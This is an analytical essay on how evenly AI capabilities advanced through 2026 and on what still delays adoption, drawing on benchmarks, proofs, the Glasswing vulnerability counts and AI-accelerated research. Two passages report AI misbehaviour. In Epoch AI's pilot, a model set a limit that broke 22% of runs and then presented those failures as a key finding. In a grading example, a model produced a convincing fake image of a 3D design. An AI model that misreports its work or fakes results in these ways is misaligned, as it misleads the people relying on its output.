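METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the length at which models succeed half the time was doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, this length was growing about as fast but was 40 to 100 times shorter. If both lengths double every four months, computer use is about two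 years behind, so abilities that improve at the same rate can still reach a given level at different times.

Even the size of an increase in a capability score is partly a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 need not represent the same increase in ability as the gap between 85 and 100. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that overall scores also contain substantial measurement noise. A small rise on several benchmarks at once may partly reflect the testing procedure.

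### One release, many records

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, seemed to make large gains at once on tests with little subject matter in common. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test.

However, a high score does not always mean a large gain. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. On Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Astra beat Sol by about 21 points but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only two. These figures come from MindStudio, a software vendor, which also notes that the older models took ARC-AGI-3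 under less favourable conditions. A performance trend follows the best model from any company, so comparing a new model only with its maker's previous one exaggerates the jump.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. This one release moved many scores, but it raised the best overall score by only two points.

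Some measures have changed very quickly. Over six months in 2026, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Winning games like this depends on avoiding serious mistakes over many successive choices, so steady improvement in each choice could produce an abrupt rise in wins.

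### Proofs and attacks in late 2026

Results outside benchmarks are harder to dismiss as products of test design. Between late July and early December 2026, AI systems settled major questions in several branches of mathematics and found new weaknesses in cryptography.

| Date | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Cryptography | An attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures |
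| 18 October | Analysis | A proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus |
| 24 November | Optimization | A faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture |
| 4 December | Topology | A disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture |
| 5 December | Cryptography | Weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet |

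*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports the HAWK attack, and *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports the local smoothing proof. Sophie Huiberts, an optimization researcher, described the November results as answers to the field's two big open problems. GeekRadar reported the topology result in December. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in the last entry separately and reported them in a joint statement.

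AI also advanced in physics during the same period. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic's newest public model with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

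The first and last dates in the table are about four months apart. By date alone, this is the closest that any of the evidence on enabling technologies comes to a simultaneous jump. Deep learning took 12 years to move from transcribing phone calls to forecasting weather, and every field needed its own data and design. The 2026 results came from two companies that build broad models, apparently without separate systems for waves and four-dimensional shapes. Two companies also found cryptographic weaknesses independently, which suggests that a general level of ability, rather than one lucky design, had made such discoveries possible.

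But this list includes only successes that people noticed afterwards, and it has no earlier trend to compare them with. A proper test would be to choose open problems across many subjects in advance, then count how many AI solved each month. Without such a test, it is hard to tell a jump in ability from a steady rise that happened to reach the difficulty of several famous problems at about the same time.

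The fields may also be less independent than they seem. All of these results depend on long chains of exact reasoning, and most can be checked mechanically. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. Lean also verified the Hirsch disproof and the main topology result. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of another of its proofs, in the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. A cryptographic attack is often easy to check too, by running it on a weakened version of the system and seeing whether it recovers the key.

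Mechanical checking lets a developer train a model on thousands of problems and reward the correct answers without paying experts to read them. After training, it lets researchers accept a result within days. The checking is also getting easier. In *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, Linford (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

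A rough calculation shows how much this overlap could matter. When n measures all have the same correlation r with one another, their average carries about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent measures. Epoch AI puts the median correlation between benchmarks of the same type at 0.79. If that figure applied to the five rows of the table, they would be worth about 1.2 independent fields. Correlations between models are not the same as correlations between discoveries, so the number is only a guide. It suggests that the results are strong evidence of a rapid advance in checkable reasoning, but much weaker evidence that every field is advancing at once.

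### Where progress has been slower

Most of the evidence suggests that AI has improved less abruptly at work a computer cannot check than at mathematics, so its progress does not seem to move all measures together. There is less evidence about such work because it is harder to measure.

Driving is one of the few kinds of robotics with a trend that can be compared with those in software and mathematics. In METR's 2025 study, the distance that Tesla's self-driving software covered between failures doubled about every 20 months, several times more slowly than task length in those two fields. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models could answer expert science questions but still struggled to count objects in a picture and to reason about physical space. Newer models have probably reduced those weaknesses. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's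 November model "almost" a general intelligence, but he meant only for intellectual tasks on a computer, and he still found it well behind people in parts of many tasks.

Laboratory work has advanced, but it is hard to judge by how much. According to *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 (11%) attached to their targets. Whether this is a jump depends on how often earlier methods succeeded with the same targets. Laboratories also had to make and test all 322 proteins, so the rate of progress depends on them as well as on the model.

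Learning from experience is another ability that has lagged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, and reported little evidence that they learned from earlier attempts. People rely on this kind of learning in most jobs, and a benchmark of separate questions does not measure it.

Grading is a further obstacle in open-ended work. A company could have another AI model judge the results, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* points out that the judge has the same weaknesses as the model it judges. In one case, a model produced a convincing but fake image of a 3D design. Catching the fake required opening the design file and inspecting the shapes, and a judge that can't reliably use the software won't do that.

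### A tie on the index, a gap at work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Both did better on well-defined tasks such as programming than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

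Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Such a large gap between the two models means that the index misses something important about this work. The gap also fits the earlier finding that Claude models were relatively strong at long computer tasks. But the tasks are few and come from one research organization, so the gap could be quite different in a law firm or a hospital.

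The ranking of models changes with the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Their test is therefore useful for comparing leading models but would tend to overstate how evenly AI is advancing across the economy.

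Partial scores can also hide how close a model is to doing a whole job. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, the model would almost never meet all 20. At 82%, it would do so about 2% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern helps explain how one model can be far better than another while both fail every task.

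A smooth improvement in AI could also produce a sudden change in what people hand over to it. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. People would hand over different tasks at about the same time only if the tasks were similarly hard for AI, and drawing a chart is much easier for current models than planning an experiment.

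## Whether AI delivered as software avoids the old delays

Epoch AI's staff did not have to buy a machine or rebuild their office when they began using an AI model to make charts. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Most of them used phones and computers they would have owned anyway. No earlier enabling technology reached so many people with so little new equipment. But delivery was only one of the things that delayed transistors, lasers and electric motors.

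### Two views of how fast AI can spread

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, describes a "rapid diffusion" position. Its supporters argue that AI differs from electricity because a company that improves a model can give every user the new version overnight, the devices needed to use it already exist, and one model serves both lawyers and chemists. They also argue that AI can write the code that connects it to a firm's existing systems and can speed up the research that improves it. In their view, more capable systems might adapt to each organization and learn on the job, and competition would pressure anyone who held back.

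The best-known case against this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that the diffusion of a disruptive technology may require changes to firms' structure, social norms and laws, and they expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. An article from the publisher O'Reilly summarizes their argument as saying that the speed of change depends on the pace of adoption rather than the pace of innovation.

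*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically sound, but it makes the dispute hard to settle because a slow start is then consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also less certain than it may sound. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that technical progress has been easier to predict than social effects, and that the effects of even current models over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess".

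### Six causes of delay

Some of the causes of past delays can be checked against deployments that have already happened.

| Cause of delay | Past example | Effect of delivering AI as software |
|---|---|---|
| Making the device cheap and reliable | Early transistors | Removes most of the user's cost, leaves reliability |
| Replacing equipment | Factory shafts and belts | Removes it for work already done on computers |
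| Inventing complements | Clear glass for optical fibre | Shortens it if the complement is also software |
| Reorganizing work | Single-storey factories | Leaves most of it |
| Training people | Bell's nine-day transistor course | Shortens it |
| Satisfying law and liability | Approval of laser surgery on the cornea | Leaves most of it |

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but it also spreads the model's faults. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, had supplied hundreds of hospitals with a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it independently at a university hospital and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The program was far simpler than a modern chatbot, but its history shows that a tool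 can be widely available for years before anyone knows how well it works.

Equipment is no obstacle to using AI for work that people already do on a screen, but it still is for other work. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, can update the software in all its cars at once, but it has to buy and equip every additional car.

AI seems to be shortening the work of writing new software. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data in which AI speeds programmers up, though the size of the gain is hard to measure, partly because some programmers no longer want to do the comparison tasks without AI. In an earlier METR trial from early 2025, which is now out of date, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

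Other complements depend on the physical world. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes five years, however quickly a model designed the drug. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign of success, such as a shrinking tumour, but someone first has to show that this sign predicts survival.

Of the old delays, the time firms need to reorganize has changed least. A firm can buy AI subscriptions in a day, but it still has to decide who checks the output and who answers for mistakes. Sarma and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found minimal economic effects from chatbots through early 2024. The study is weak evidence about the much better models of 2026, though the survey finding that hours of use per worker have stayed flat is also consistent with small effects. People who expect rapid diffusion can argue that new firms will build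 their work around AI from the start, as new factories did with electric motors, but those firms would still have to win customers from the old ones.

Training users is quicker because they can give a chatbot instructions in ordinary language, but they still have to learn where it fails. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, than consultants without it when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did substantially worse. The limits change with each new model, so users have to relearn some of them.

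Companies often need separate legal approval in each place they operate. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it could not charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours until California's regulator agreed in August 2023. Part of that delay was technical, since San Francisco is harder to drive in. Regulators can also adapt to software. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration completed guidance on how makers of AI medical devices can get planned updates authorized in advance, so that they need not apply again for each one.

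If AI speeds up only design and programming, fields benefit sooner, but the gaps between them that come from trials and approvals stay the same. Suppose that two fields each need eight years of design and programming, after which one needs four years of trials and approvals and the other needs one. Without AI, they take 12 and 9 years. If AI makes the design and programming ten times faster, they take 4.8 and 1.8 years, which are still three years apart. If the gap had come from design and programming, it would have shrunk to a tenth of its size.

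### Spreadsheets, search and apps

Factory electrification is a distant comparison for a product that people download. Earlier software is closer, and it supports each side on different points.

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, in 1979. An accountant who owned an Apple II could start using it at once, but few accountants owned one. In 1993, fewer than half of American workers used a computer at work. Spreadsheets could spread only as fast as computers did, a delay that AI has largely escaped. Spreadsheets also changed work over a long period. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Spreadsheets were only one cause, and the totals do not show when most of the change happened.

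Web search met fewer obstacles. AltaVista opened in 1995 and Google in 1998, and anyone with a browser could use them without training or permission. A chemist and a lawyer got the same improvement on the same day, which makes search the closest earlier parallel to a chatbot. But finding information faster does not by itself improve each field's own measures of performance. The effects on business also took time. American newspapers' advertising revenue did not peak until about 2005, and search was only one of several reasons it then fell.

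Smartphone apps show how quickly people can invent complements once the tools and the sales channel exist. Apple's App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps and had 65,000 a year later. However, only 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011, according to the Pew Research Center, and the share did not reach 77% until 2016.

Local law also delayed apps. Uber began offering rides in New York City in 2011, but ride-hailing did not become legal in most of the rest of New York State until June 2017. The app, the phones and the drivers' cars were much the same in both places, so better software would have done little to close the six-year gap.

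People who expect AI to spread quickly can reasonably reply that a spreadsheet could not adapt itself to an office or teach a beginner how to use it. Complements and training could therefore delay AI less than they delayed these earlier technologies. Legal delays are a stronger objection to the rapid view, because they had little to do with a shortage of skilled labour.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

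Repairing software should be one of the easiest places for AI to avoid delay. People can find a flaw, write a fix and distribute it entirely on computers, usually without a regulator's approval. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, which is maintained by small groups of people, many of them volunteers.

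AI has become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The table gives Anthropic's count for 2 November 2026, reported in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

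| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside experts reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed flaws that the experts judged valid | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |
| Repairs marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The last figure attracted the most attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since September, while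 the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

The ledger undercounts repairs. KIberblick points out that Anthropic counts 629 flaws that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they replied to the report, which raises the share to about 12%. At the seven-month average of roughly 90 repairs a month, the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years to repair, though the pace may pick up because many reports are recent. The figures also omit repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has some interest in a harsh verdict.

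People are the bottleneck at several stages. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings themselves. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the scanner also sends proposed repairs. A maintainer still has to confirm that each repair works and doesn't break other programs that use the same code.

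Unreliable reports add to the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described low-severity flaws. In another comparison, which KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

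A software fix does not protect anyone until users install it. Organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. A chatbot's maker can update it for every user at once because the maker runs the computers, but most other software runs on machines that belong to someone else.

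Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits this case, since a huge gain in one step produced a much smaller gain in the result. But much of the remaining work is checking, which more reliable AI could do. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that confirms each flaw and includes a demonstration before a maintainer sees the report. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings across 15 projects. The sample is small and KIberblick is describing its own product, but the contrast with this case suggests that unreliability causes part of what looks like an organizational delay. That part could shrink quickly as models improve.

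### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to reorganize. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models a feedback loop that might follow, in which better AI automates more of the tasks in the economy and in research. The extra output pays for more chips, and the extra research produces better chips and more efficient software, which together produce better AI.

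Davidson measures takeoff from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His median estimate of its length was about three years. AI can "readily" do a task if an organization that made it a priority could complete the necessary engineering and changes to its work within a year. Davidson therefore assumes that a willing organization can adapt quickly, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Sarma and colleagues add that the results depend mainly on how fast AI can automate research and how much of it, both of which are highly uncertain. They also note that under many assumptions AI has already transformed the world substantially by the time it reaches full human ability, so the model does not necessarily imply a surprise.

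By November 2026 there was some evidence about the research part of this loop. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures:

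- METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before.
- Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.
- METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

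The estimate is important but hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and on the efficiency of the software. Let the yearly growth rates of these inputs be c and a, so that total progress is a + c. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, software must now improve at a rate of

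2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

If a and c were equal at first, software progress has tripled. Researchers need time to think of ideas and computing to test them. Cotra assumes that labour and computing matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of research labour. Tripling that progress therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for a range of assumptions and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, and reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate 12 times.

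The same arithmetic shows why physical limits still constrain research. If software and computing contribute equally to progress at first, and labour becomes 100 times as productive while computing grows at its old rate, software progress becomes ten times as fast but total progress only 5.5 times as fast. The gain could be much smaller if experiments were a strict bottleneck. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work, even instant coding can only double their output.

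Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) largely agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the acceleration is easier to see once unreleased models are included. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

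This is the best evidence that AI avoids one of the old delays, since transistors did not help Bell's engineers design better transistors within months. But the evidence comes from one company and covers well-specified tasks. AI research could keep accelerating without hospitals, courts and building sites changing any faster.

### What is still physical

AI models reach users as software, but they run in data centres full of new equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this spending is for AI, but most of the increase probably is.

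Much of the money is spent on chips. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in one quarter, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, Xinhua reported in November 2026. Access to chips also affects how often a company can improve its software. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026).

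The chips need electricity too. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $50 to 60 billion, of which Nvidia receives roughly $35 billion. At that price, Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter of 2026 would equip sites drawing about three gigawatts. This is a rough estimate, since newer chips may cost more for each watt they use. Growth is also rapid. If the 2.5-fold yearly rise in the computing power of AI chips sold and the 40% yearly gain in their energy efficiency both continue, the electricity that each quarter's new chips need grows by

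2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year

and doubles about every 14 months. Power companies have to build generators and transmission lines to keep up, and those do not arrive as updates.

Spending on this scale moves some of the old capital investment from the user to the supplier. A factory owner in 1910 had to pay for motors, while an accountant in 2026 pays a subscription and the supplier pays for the data centre. Many fields can therefore start using AI at once, but a shortage of chips or power would slow them all together. Only delays from trials, local law and reorganization stagger the spread, because they differ from one field to the next.
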